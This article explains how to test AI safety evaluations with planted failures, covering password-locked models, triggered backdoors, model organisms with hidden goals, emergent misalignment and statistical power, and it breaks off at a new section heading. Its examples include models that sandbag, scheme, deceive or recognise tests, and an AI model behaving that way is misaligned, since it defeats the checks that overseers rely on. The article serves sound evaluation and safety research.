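# Sensitivity checks for AI safety evaluations: testing the test with known failures and known fixes

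## Why can a safety score that never changes mislead?

AI developers and the outside bodies that check their work rely heavily on evaluations to judge whether a model is safe. An evaluation puts an AI system in set situations and scores what it does. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which give every model the same fixed set of prompts and apply the same scoring rule. Companies and governments base major decisions about releasing models partly on such tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The scores are usually simple. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) used a proportion of passes and failures as their main or only measure.

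A sensitivity check tests the evaluation itself. Researchers introduce a known failure into a system, repair one, or change something that should not matter, then check whether the score responds as it should. The need for these checks is clearest when a score never changes.

Suppose a test for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, has 300 prompts. In each, a user makes a false claim, such as that antibiotics cure colds, and asks for help with something that depends on it. A second model, the judge, marks whether each answer goes along with the claim. The score is the percentage of answers that do not, and the testers flag any model that scores below 90%. They test thirty models of various sizes and ages, and all of them score 97%.

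A safety score that never changes is good news if the test works. To check whether it does, testers need cases for which they already know the right answer. A positive control is a case known to contain the failure, such as a model deliberately trained to agree with false claims, and a working test must flag it. A negative control is a case known to lack the failure, or a change unrelated to it, and a working test must not react to it. The test's detection rate, also called its sensitivity, is the share of positive controls it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of negative controls it flags.

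Testers need the false-alarm rate as well as the detection rate, because anyone can get a perfect detection rate by flagging everything. The benchmark R-Judge asks models to say which of 571 records of AI agents at work are unsafe, and 52.7% of them are. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent-safety benchmarks, calculates that an entrant that answers "unsafe" every time would get an F1 of 0.690. F1 is a common summary score that combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. That score beats five of the 21 real models in the comparison, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

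Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, report a detection rate together with a false alarm rate. They used a system prompt to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs, this instruction applied only to one category of harm or only after a trigger phrase. The researchers then looked for unusual patterns of passes and failures. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models, they caught at least 80% of the selective cases. The same statistic can miss caution spread evenly over every item, and detecting that requires an earlier score for the same model. A test can therefore have a high detection rate for one kind of failure and a very low one for another.

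### Six explanations for the same 97%

All thirty models may in fact resist false claims about equally well, perhaps because their developers all trained against the same well-known fault.

A safety score may also stay the same because the prompts are too easy. A benchmark is called "saturated" when many models score close to the top, so that it no longer separates them well. Scores can also get stuck near the bottom. A 3% failure rate is near the floor if one counts failures and near the ceiling if one counts passes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a study of sixty widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation. The survey cautions that scores can bunch together well below 100%, and that bunching alone does not prove a benchmark invalid.

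Item response theory, the branch of test statistics that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues borrowed, puts a number on what an easy item is worth. In their model, the information that an item gives about the model taking it is

$$I = a^2 P(1-P)$$

where *P* is the model's chance of passing the item and *a* is how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker models. The product *P*(1 − *P*) is 0.25 for an item that the model passes half the time. At 97% it is 0.029, less than an eighth as much. An item that every model passes carries no information about differences between them, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues threw such items out before they began. Not many were completely dead: of 5,255 items across eight safety benchmarks, 5,067 survived the cull. But for several of the benchmarks about ten well-chosen items were enough to recover the full score, which suggests how little the rest were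 adding.

The test situations may also never provoke the behaviour. A model whose training data repeatedly says that antibiotics don't cure colds is under little pressure to agree with a user who politely claims, once, that they do. It might become sycophantic only when the user insists, claims to be a doctor, or has been getting upset for twenty messages. Tests made of single questions don't cover these cases, and Yu and colleagues found that 68% of safety benchmarks rely on isolated, single-turn exchanges.

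The judge can also keep a score from changing. Suppose it checks only whether an assistant openly endorses the false claim. An assistant that never mentions the claim but writes a patient leaflet that assumes it will pass every time, and since the same judge scores all thirty models, this error raises all their scores. In a demonstration benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues compared a model judge with an expert on 30 sampled answers. The two agreed exactly on 77% and disagreed mainly where the expert saw a meaning that was not stated outright. Thirty answers is a small sample, but the disagreements suggest that a model judge may miss subtle failures.

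Averaging can hide a failure that the judge did catch. Suppose nine of the 300 prompts concern medicines. A model that fails nine prompts scattered across the set and a model that fails all nine medical prompts both score 97%, but the second is more dangerous to people who ask about medicines. Averaging over several benchmarks can be worse, because gains on one can cancel losses on another. Across the models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied, those that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless requests that merely look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Making a model stricter may therefore barely change its combined score.

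Finally, the model may recognise the test and behave better than it otherwise would. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Adding more prompts of the same kind does not fix it. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a model settles on a single policy once it infers that it is being tested, everything the testers then observe depends on that one decision. In that case, later good answers add little new evidence.

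All six explanations predict the same 97% scores, so a thirty-first model at 97% would not help to choose between them. Testing a model with a planted failure would help, because its score will drop if the test works and stay at 97% if the prompts are too easy or the judge cannot recognize the failure.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have the fault, and the test wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Then 855 of the 900 sound models pass. The lower the test's detection rate, the more of the 100 faulty models pass too.

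| Detection rate | Faulty models that pass, of 100 | Sound models that pass, of 900 | Chance that a passing model is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 855 | about 0.1% |
| 60% | 40 | 855 | about 4.5% |
| 5% | 95 | 855 | 10% |

Before the test, any given model had a 10% chance of having the fault. If the test has a detection rate of 99%, a pass cuts that chance to roughly one in 860. With a rate of 60%, a pass cuts it by a little more than half, which is probably less than a reader of "passed all safety tests" would assume. In the bottom row, a pass leaves the chance at 10%, because the test flags 5% of models whether they are faulty or sound.

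The general rule is short. Write *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate. Then

$$\text{odds of a fault after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

The fraction is a likelihood ratio, the probability that a faulty model passes divided by the probability that a sound one does. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds that the model is faulty. A pass is evidence that the model is sound only to the extent that a faulty model would have been less likely to pass.

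Kaur applies the same ratio to red teaming, in which testers attack a model to make it misbehave. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attack cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. But a failed attack leaves those odds unchanged if the attack succeeds against 90% of both, even though the headline figure is still 90% success against unsafe models.

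Kaur partly defends clean results as evidence. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the likelihood ratio for a harm rate of 1% relative to 0.5% is about 0.07, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. For a rate of 0.1% relative to 0.05%, the same result gives a ratio of 0.77, which is very weak evidence. Both figures assume that the prompts act as roughly independent trials. An evaluation's detection threshold, the smallest failure it can reliably flag, therefore matters as much as whether it can flag a large one.

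In 2025, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist publicly raised this problem with Anthropic's system card (a long report on testing) for its Claude 4 models. The writer repeatedly asked whether Anthropic would have seen the same results if the model had been deceptive and misaligned. On nostalgebraist's reading, Anthropic ran the same evaluations on successive snapshots of the model, used the results to guide training, and released a snapshot once enough of the results were good. A model released this way is bound to pass the tests, whether it has good values, has learned to behave well only on those particular cases, or detects when it is being tested.

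Members of the team that wrote the card disputed parts of this. They said they had relied mostly on adaptive searches for bad behaviour rather than fixed test sets, and had never offered the assessment as proof of safety. One of them argued that a deceptive model would very likely have slipped up at some point, because the team had examined earlier models and early snapshots in similar ways. He granted that these methods could not fully rule out deception.

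This is the right kind of answer because it is a claim about the detection rate, but nobody had measured that rate. The closest thing to a positive control was accidental. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early snapshot, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised against deploying it. Apollo's tests could therefore detect at least one kind of scheming model. But Apollo did not test the version that Anthropic released, and detecting a snapshot that schemed openly is weak evidence that the tests would detect a model that schemes more carefully.

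### Drug trials have the same problem

Drug regulators call what was missing "assay sensitivity". The term appears in the FDA's *E10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US edition of a guideline from the ICH, which aligns the rules for testing medicines across countries. EMA, the European regulator, also directs trial designers to E10 in its draft guideline on showing that two treatments are equivalent.

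Suppose a company wants to prove that its new drug works by showing that patients do as well on it as on an established one, and the two groups come out equal. This result shows that the new drug works only if the established drug worked in that trial, because the groups would also look alike if neither drug did anything. FDA uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Finding a difference demonstrates this ability, but if a trial finds no difference, other evidence is needed to show that it could have detected one.

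Good drugs and careful investigators do not guarantee that proof. The guideline lists depression, anxiety and angina among the conditions where many trials have shown that standard drugs work, yet even well-controlled trials do not reliably show a difference from placebo. Some of the causes it gives also occur in AI evaluations. Patients who tend to recover on their own leave no room for the drug to help, which is a ceiling effect. Staff who know that every patient is on a potentially active drug tend to read blood pressures as normal, which makes them lenient judges.

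One way to argue that a drug trial could have detected a working drug is to show that past trials of the same design regularly distinguished working drugs from useless ones, and that the new trial followed that design closely. This argument weakens as conditions change, and in AI they change fast. A benchmark that separated the models of three years ago may not separate today's. The other way is to run a trial with three arms, in which some patients get the new drug, some a placebo, and some a drug already proven to work. If the proven drug does better than the placebo, the investigators know that this trial, with these patients and staff, could have detected a working drug.

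The guideline's passage on side effects is the most useful one for AI safety. A company that wants to show that its drug does not cause liver damage, for example, may report equal rates of damage in the drug and placebo groups. FDA says that interpreting this result requires knowing that the trial would have detected the damage if the drug had caused it, and that such a study should ordinarily include a drug that does cause liver damage. The same design applied to AI models is a sensitivity check with a planted failure. Testers run the model they are worried about, a baseline model without the suspected fault, and a copy of the baseline with that fault planted in it.

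An investigator who hopes to find a difference has a strong incentive to run a careful trial, because most sloppiness makes differences harder to detect. That incentive is much weaker for an investigator who hopes to find no difference, or for a developer who hopes for a safety score of 97%. Medicine has a partial check on this, because some kinds of sloppiness widen the margin of error until the claim of "no difference" fails. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report a single figure with no margin of error, so they often lack even that check.

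### The score has to respond to the right thing

Psychologists call a test valid if it measures what its makers claim it measures. *The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. The prevailing theory instead emphasized correlation and meaning. The paper concludes that researchers validating a test should study how the attribute produces the score, not how the attribute relates to other attributes.

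A score can correlate with sycophancy without being caused by it. Suppose larger models really are less sycophantic and also do better on a harder version of the sycophancy test, but they do better on the test only because they know more about antibiotics. If one of them were then trained to flatter users about their business plans and poems, its score might not change at all.

A safety score that never changes is hard to interpret. On the causal account of validity, a test's score has to change when the attribute it measures changes. If thirty models are equally honest with their users, a perfect honesty test and a test that can't detect dishonesty will both give every model the same score. To tell the two tests apart, evaluators have to vary the models' honesty on purpose.

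A single safety score is valid only if safety exists as a single attribute. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for common factors behind their eight benchmarks, one factor explained 47% of the variance between models and fitted poorly. Three factors explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. A planted failure in truthfulness should lower a truthfulness score, but there is no particular reason to expect it to affect a measure of refusals. A sensitivity check therefore has to start by specifying which attribute the test is supposed to detect changes in.

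A test should also be insensitive to irrelevant changes. The sycophancy score should fall when a model becomes more willing to endorse false claims, but not when someone changes "I'm sure that" to "I'm certain that" in the prompts or updates the judge. Yu and colleagues report that safety scores frequently shift with changes like these. A score that varies is therefore not necessarily more informative than one that stays at 97. If a planted failure lowers the score by four points and a wording change lowers it by five, a tester who sees a four-point drop can't tell which of the two caused it.

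## How is a known failure planted, and how is its presence confirmed?

In an evaluation, someone writes the scenarios, the model responds, the test harness (the software that runs the model and records what happens) saves a transcript, a judge reads it, and a formula turns the judge's marks into a score. Researchers can plant a failure at any of these steps, but the check then covers only the steps that come after it. Planting a failure late takes little work, but planting one early often means training a model and then showing that the training worked.

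### Editing transcripts and instructions

The easiest method is to edit a recorded transcript. In the sycophancy test described earlier, a tester could take an answer that corrects the claim about antibiotics and rewrite it as a patient leaflet that assumes the claim is true. If the judge passes the leaflet, the judge is at fault. A tester can make dozens of these edits in an afternoon. But because the tester writes the failure, this method doesn't show whether the scenarios would ever lead a model to write such a leaflet.

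Language models can make the edits that plant a failure. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, had GPT-4 take working programs, break them and explain what was now wrong. This gave them 3,726 usable cases, each with a reference explanation, for testing how well other models could explain the faults. Other teams plant faults in transcripts of longer workflows. Edits can leave traces, such as a sudden change of tone, and a judge may react to those instead of the failure. Testers can check whether a judge is reacting to the editing by rewriting other transcripts just as heavily, without adding a failure, and seeing if it flags those too.

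With slightly more effort, testers can use the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, to tell the model to misbehave. An instruction such as "Agree with whatever the user believes" takes a minute to write, and the whole evaluation then runs, from scenario to score. Bloom, an automated evaluation tool, was tested on models prompted this way. The judge must not see the system prompt, because it would reveal the planted failure.

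A model instructed to flatter will do so with very little prompting, so if it passes the sycophancy test, the test is badly flawed. If it fails, the tester learns that the scenarios leave room for sycophancy and that the judge can detect it. This result doesn't show whether the same scenarios would elicit flattery from a model with only a mild tendency to flatter.

### Training the failure in

Researchers usually fine-tune a model to make it misbehave without being told to. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. They call the result a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

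*Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 essay from researchers at Anthropic, argued for deliberately building misaligned models to study. There were no strong real examples of the failures that worried the field most, such as a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal after release. Waiting for a natural case would not help much, because a model that deceives people well will also evade the methods for finding it. If researchers build the deceptive model themselves, they know it is deceptive and can test whether red teaming or interpretability tools (tools that examine a model's internal workings) detect this. The essay also argued that AI companies and governments might one day have to agree on something expensive, such as a pause in building larger models, and that undeniable examples of the danger would make agreement easier.

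The essay set out a scale of realism. At the bottom, a model misbehaves because researchers explicitly trained or prompted it to. Further up, the behaviour emerges in a setting chosen to encourage it, then in ordinary training, and at the top it emerges despite training designed to prevent it. The plan was to start with "maximal spoonfeeding" and gradually reduce the help. Most of the planted failures in this section sit at or near the bottom, which is good enough for a positive control but provides no evidence about how often the failure would arise naturally. The essay described its least realistic organisms as mere existence proofs.

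The simplest training material is demonstrations, which are example conversations where the assistant behaves badly. The prompt contains no sign of the planted failure, so the resulting model tests the scenarios, judge and scoring together. However, the model may learn to misbehave only on prompts that resemble its training examples. If the evaluation's prompts also resemble them, its detection rate will be too high. Preference training, usually done with direct preference optimization (DPO), is a variant that uses pairs of answers and makes the model more likely to give the preferred one.

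A more expensive approach trains the model on documents that describe the behaviour. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used it to give a Llama model a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in reward models, which score answers during training. The documents described about fifty supposed flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, film recommendations and needless decimal places. The researchers then used preference training to reward the model for exploiting most of these flaws. They held five back and removed every training example to which any of the five applied.

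Preference training also made the model exploit the five held-back flaws more often, although it had only read about them. This suggests that the model had learned something like a general aim of pleasing the reward model, not just a list of habits. A version trained on demonstrations instead of preference pairs generalised less well. Testing an evaluation that claims to detect hidden goals requires planting a general aim like this one, because a list of habits would not test that claim. This still leaves untested whether the evaluation would find a goal that a model had never seen described in writing.

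The planting method can change the result even when the failure stays the same. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) planted three harmless quirks: eight false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military conversations. The models acquired these quirks through prompting, demonstrations, documents or preference training, and how well interpretability tools recovered the quirks depended strongly on the method. A reported detection rate is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both the failure and how it was planted.

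### Failures that wait for a cue

Researchers can also test an evaluation's coverage by training a model to misbehave only when its prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. If the scenarios never include the trigger, the model should pass, which shows that the evaluation can miss a dangerous model. The testers can then add the trigger to the same scenarios. If the judge now flags the model, the judge can recognize the misbehavior and the original scenarios were too narrow. The saboteur models in some blind audits misbehave selectively in a similar way. But a fixed phrase is much more clear-cut than most natural conditions, and it is a poor substitute for a user who has been upset for twenty messages.

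Password-locked models, which Greenblatt and colleagues introduced in 2024, reverse this design. They address a problem with evaluations of dangerous abilities. A model that does badly at a dangerous task may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to draw it out, for example because the model deliberately underperformed, which is called sandbagging.

The researchers trained a capable model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password, in which case it answered as well as it could. For programming, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated the poor answers of one with 1 billion. Because the same weights solve the problems when the password is present, the ability must be hidden rather than gone. If the researchers had only trained the model to do badly, they couldn't have told which was true. The score with the password also shows how much performance there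 is to recover.

The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from a mediocre model, performance stayed well short of the ceiling, however many the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this result weakened a safety evaluation in which Anthropic had looked for dangerous abilities in Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, worked only when the locked model sometimes answered correctly by luck. It did worse in mathematics, where the weak model being imitated was very poor at the task.

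As a negative control, they also trained the locked models on the weak model's own answers. This should have unlocked nothing, but scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Some of the recovery may therefore come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the quality of the demonstrations.

A password lock is a simple rule, but a natural reason for withholding an ability could be much more complex. Fine-tuning may also produce shallow locks. In a toy experiment, small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning. The researchers did not try to protect the locks against clever prompts, so they warned against using these models to test methods that rely on prompting.

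### Borrowing a failure

A developer can create some positive controls by removing a safeguard instead of planting a failure, either by switching off a filter or by testing a version of the model from before it learned to refuse harmful requests. This is easy for whoever controls the system and usually impossible for anyone else, although people with access to a model's weights can undo much of its safety training with a small amount of fine-tuning. With the safeguard gone, a misuse evaluation should record more harmful answers. If it does, every step of the evaluation, from scenario to score, has responded to the change. But the check covers only failures that the safeguard was preventing. Removing a filter for weapons questions won't show whether the evaluation can detect sycophancy. If the score doesn't change, the evaluation may be insensitive, or a second safeguard may have blocked the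 same answers.

An older model with a known fault is the most natural positive control. The early snapshot of Claude that Apollo tested served as one by accident. Nobody planted the fault, so it leaves no artificial traces that the evaluation could detect instead. But an older model usually differs from its successor in many other ways. It knows less, writes worse and misunderstands more questions, and any of these may lower its safety score. The evidence that it is worse must also come from outside the evaluation being tested, such as from user complaints, because relying on an earlier result from the same evaluation would be circular.

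### Did it work?

Every planted failure needs a manipulation check, which is evidence from outside the evaluation that the model has the failure. Without one, a tester who trains a model to be sycophantic and then sees it pass the sycophancy test can't tell whether the test missed the failure or the training didn't work.

Suppose researchers plant a failure in 20 models and the evaluation flags 12. An independent check finds that the failure took hold in 18 models, including those 12, so the detection rate is 12 out of 18, or 67%. If the researchers instead use the evaluation itself to decide which plantings succeeded, they will discard the other eight models and report 12 out of 12, a perfect score they would get however many failures the evaluation missed. Reusing only part of the evaluation in the check carries a milder form of the same risk, because a blind spot in a shared judge will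 affect both. Fresh prompts and human readers are safer, and where a failure is easy to recognize from the text, such as chocolate in a recipe, a simple word search is enough.

The check should show that the behaviour appears where the researchers intended, and how often. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, recommend measuring this twice, once on prompts that contain the trigger and once on the same prompts without it. In one of their models, the planted fault is a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. A model that diagnosed it in everybody would have a perfect rate on the women but no gender bias, which only the comparison with men would reveal. The rate also matters for interpreting the detection result, because a test can easily catch a model that misbehaves in 90% of conversations and may reasonably miss one that does so in 0.1%.

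The check for a planted failure should also show that the model is otherwise intact, which builders have often neglected. Wang and colleagues looked at eleven earlier projects, including AuditBench, a suite of models with planted hidden behaviours. All eleven measured how often the target behaviour appeared, but only four clearly measured whether the model kept its general knowledge, and none fully measured whether it could still hold a normal conversation.

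A model with a planted failure often can't answer other questions well, or at all. Wang and colleagues compared two models that showed the same planted quirk about 71% of the time. On ordinary questions, one answered normally and the other kept repeating itself. A model from another project followed a hidden rule when deciding whether to buy a car, but its training had taught it to answer only "yes" or "no", so it gave no reason when asked to explain a decision. An auditor who relied on questioning that model would fail regardless of skill.

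Damage to a model can raise or lower the detection rate, because garbled answers can either alert an auditor or hide the evidence. Wang and colleagues found signs that damage can hide a quirk when they re-examined 19 models with the quirks from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The logit lens, an interpretability tool that translates a model's intermediate states into words, recovered the quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A correlation across 19 models doesn't establish a cause, but it suggests that some published failures to detect a planted behaviour may be partly due to damage to the model.

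Sometimes the planting simply fails. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen datasets of bad behaviour. Two of these datasets directly trained a behaviour that the researchers also measured: hallucination (making things up) in one case and sycophancy in the other. They expressed the change in each behaviour as

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

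where *r* is the rate of bad answers. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now gives a bad answer every time.

| Model | Hallucination after hallucination training | Sycophancy after sycophancy training | Average spread to other subjects, all thirteen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.995 | 0.675 | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.974 | 0.224 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.831 | 0.455 | 0.236 |
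| Gemma-3-12B | 0.479 | 0.832 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.672 | 0.263 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.930 | 0.535 | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.010 | 0.053 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.001 |

The last two models barely changed even in the behaviours that the training targeted. Qwen3.8-27B may never have learned the bad behaviour, so the bottom right-hand figure isn't evidence that it resists bad influences. Domingues and colleagues argue that the training ran properly, and suggest that their fine-tuning method has less effect on this model's unusual architecture. Whatever the reason, a model like this can't serve as a positive control for hallucination or sycophancy.

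A weakness of this manipulation check is that it used the benchmark's own judges and questions. It also covered only subjects absent from the training data, which left 23 of 400 questions for hallucination and 71 of 400 for sycophancy. The same judges and questions detected large changes in other models, so the judges probably did not miss misbehavior in these two. But the two models may have learned to misbehave only on the training subjects. Reading a few dozen of their answers on those subjects would probably show whether they did.

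### When the side effect sets off the alarm

The right-hand column of the table measures emergent misalignment, in which training a model narrowly on one bad behaviour leads to many others. Domingues and colleagues recount that Betley and colleagues discovered it after fine-tuning GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and argued for wiping out humanity.

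Training a model to show one failure can also cause others, which can make a sensitivity check misleading. Suppose testers want to know whether an evaluation can detect a coding assistant that writes insecure code. They train one, the evaluation flags it, and they record a success. But the evaluation may have flagged a side effect of the training, such as a remark about electrocution, rather than the insecure code. If so, a real assistant that wrote insecure code but otherwise behaved well would pass.

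To find out which behaviours spread beyond the subject of fine-tuning, Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,202 questions that scores eight behaviours separately: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. They left out questions on the subject of each model's training, so that the scores measured only the spread. They also trained a benign twin for each model, using the same prompts with good answers in place of bad ones for twelve of the thirteen datasets. The average shift was 0.233 for the models trained on bad answers and −0.023 for the twins, so the bad answers caused the change rather than fine-tuning itself.

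Most earlier studies reduce emergent misalignment to one number, the share of bad answers to eight open-ended questions. That number tracks the overall amount of misbehaviour quite well, with a correlation of 0.84, but is much less informative about the kind. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates on the eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, at least one of the eight behaviours measured differed by more than 0.20. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18 and training on wrong mathematics raised deception by 0.31, yet both produced a rate of 0.00 on the eight questions.

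Deception rose the most in nine of the thirteen datasets, but this result is uncertain. The models already gave deceptive answers to 40–70% of the questions before any training, and the formula magnifies a rise from a high starting point. For example, Gemma-4-31B's shift of 0.425 corresponds to a rise of about 12 percentage points. The two judges also agreed only modestly with a human reader about deception, scoring 0.44 and 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It seems well supported that some kinds of misbehaviour spread more than others, but confirming that deception spreads most would require better judges.

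The eight behaviours mostly rose together, and a single underlying factor accounted for 77.5% of the variation between models. A broad evaluation will therefore often catch a narrowly planted failure through its side effects, which inflates the detection rate. The rate can also be misleadingly low. Help with weapons shifted by only 0.042 on average, so a weapons evaluation that doesn't react to a model trained on bad medical advice hasn't necessarily missed anything.

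Testers can avoid mistaking a side effect for the planted failure by counting a detection only when the evaluation flags the planted behaviour, and by running a benign twin alongside. They can also plant the same failure in more than one way, because the side effects differ by method. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured how inducing one trait changes others. The pattern of side effects from reinforcement learning correlated at only 0.42 with the pattern from fine-tuning on examples, and at 0.52 with that from a system prompt on the same model. If an evaluation catches a failure however it is planted, the evaluation is most likely detecting the failure itself.

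Better training can also limit the damage to the organism. Wang and colleagues recommend preference pairs over demonstrations. They also advise against routinely mixing ordinary conversations into the training data, which other researchers had suggested as a way to make planted behaviour less obvious inside the model. In some of the models that they re-examined, this mixing came with worse conversation and less natural reasoning. Their last recommendation is to blend the finished organism with the baseline model by averaging their weights:

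$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{baseline}} + q\,W_{\text{organism}}$$

At *q* = 1 the model is the full organism, and at *q* = 0 it is the baseline. Values in between sacrifice some of the planted behaviour for a healthier model, and they let testers plant the same failure at several strengths. The behaviour may not fade in proportion to *q*, so the manipulation check has to measure its rate again at every setting.

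## How small a change can an evaluation detect?

Testers can plant the same failure at several strengths, for example by blending weights, to find out how strong it must be for an evaluation to detect it. At each strength, or dose, they estimate the probability that the evaluation flags the model. Plotting these probabilities against dose gives the evaluation's dose-response curve. The detection threshold is the dose at which the curve reaches a stated probability, usually 80%.

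A writer on the forum LessWrong proposed drawing this curve for each type of misalignment, for example by raising a model's sycophancy rate from 5% to 50%. The proposal puts the threshold where the curve meets zero. Most tests have no such point because they sometimes raise false alarms, so the curve starts at the false-positive rate. A threshold therefore needs a stated probability of detection.

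### A worked example

Suppose a sycophancy test has 200 prompts. A baseline model goes along with false claims in 2% of trials, and a copy trained to be sycophantic does so in 60%. The testers can create weaker failures without training more models. They send a randomly chosen share *d* of the prompts to the sycophantic copy and the rest to the baseline, then score all the answers as if they came from one model. The expected failure rate of this mixture is

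$$r = (1-d) \times 0.02 + d \times 0.60$$

The testers also run the baseline alone for 200 trials. They flag the mixture if it fails significantly more often, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The chance that they flag it, which statisticians call the power of the test, is approximately

$$\text{power} = \Phi\left(\frac{r-0.02}{SE} - 1.96\right), \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98 + r(1-r)}{200}}$$

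where *SE* is the standard error of the difference between the two rates, and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

| Dose | Expected failure rate | Expected failures in 200 trials | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 4 | 2.5% |
| 2% | 3.2% | 6 | 11% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 10 | 36% |
| 7.5% | 6.4% | 13 | 59% |
| 10% | 7.8% | 16 | 77% |
| 15% | 10.7% | 21 | 95% |
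| 25% | 16.5% | 33 | over 99% |

The curve crosses 80% at a dose of about 10.5%, where the mixture fails on about 8% of prompts. A model would have to be sycophantic four times as often as the baseline for this test to detect the change reliably. At a dose of 5%, which more than doubles the failure rate, the test misses the change about two-thirds of the time. These figures are slightly optimistic because the normal approximation is rough when the baseline fails only four times, and an exact test would detect somewhat less.

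The power analysis in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar answer. With 200 trials per group, that study had 80% power only for Cohen's *h* of at least 0.28. Cohen's *h* measures the gap between two rates on a scale that stretches out near 0% and 100%:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

An *h* of 0.28 corresponds to a rise from 2% to 7.7% or from 50% to 64%, so a detection threshold in percentage points means little without the baseline rate.

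The mixture takes little effort to make, but it probably makes the test look more sensitive than it is. All the added failures come from a strongly sycophantic model, so many will be blatant. A model that naturally fails on 8% of prompts may fail more subtly, and the judge may miss some of those failures. If the judge missed a quarter of all failures, the threshold would rise from a dose of 10.5% to about 13%.

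### How many trials are enough?

To find how many trials each model needs, testers can turn the calculation round:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Distinguishing a 5% failure rate from a 2% rate takes about 590 trials per model. Distinguishing 3% from 2% takes about 3,800, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates.

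Many failures that worry safety researchers are rarer than this. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that published rates of emergent misalignment in open models are often below 1%. Telling 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), which tested whether narrative details sway a model's approval decisions, calculates that 20 runs per condition could detect only a difference of more than 40 percentage points. That study pooled 14,618 runs to lower the threshold to about 2 points.

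Sometimes a model doesn't fail in any trial. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred clean trials are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%, which is higher than the baseline's rate in the worked example. The 520 harmless answers in Kaur's example are consistent with a rate of up to about 0.6%.

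The usual formula for error bars gives a margin of error of zero here, because it estimates uncertainty from the spread of the results, and a hundred identical results have no spread. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the formula's intervals are also too narrow in less extreme cases. In their simulations, nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which runs from 0% to 3.7% after a hundred clean trials.

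### Giving both models the same prompts

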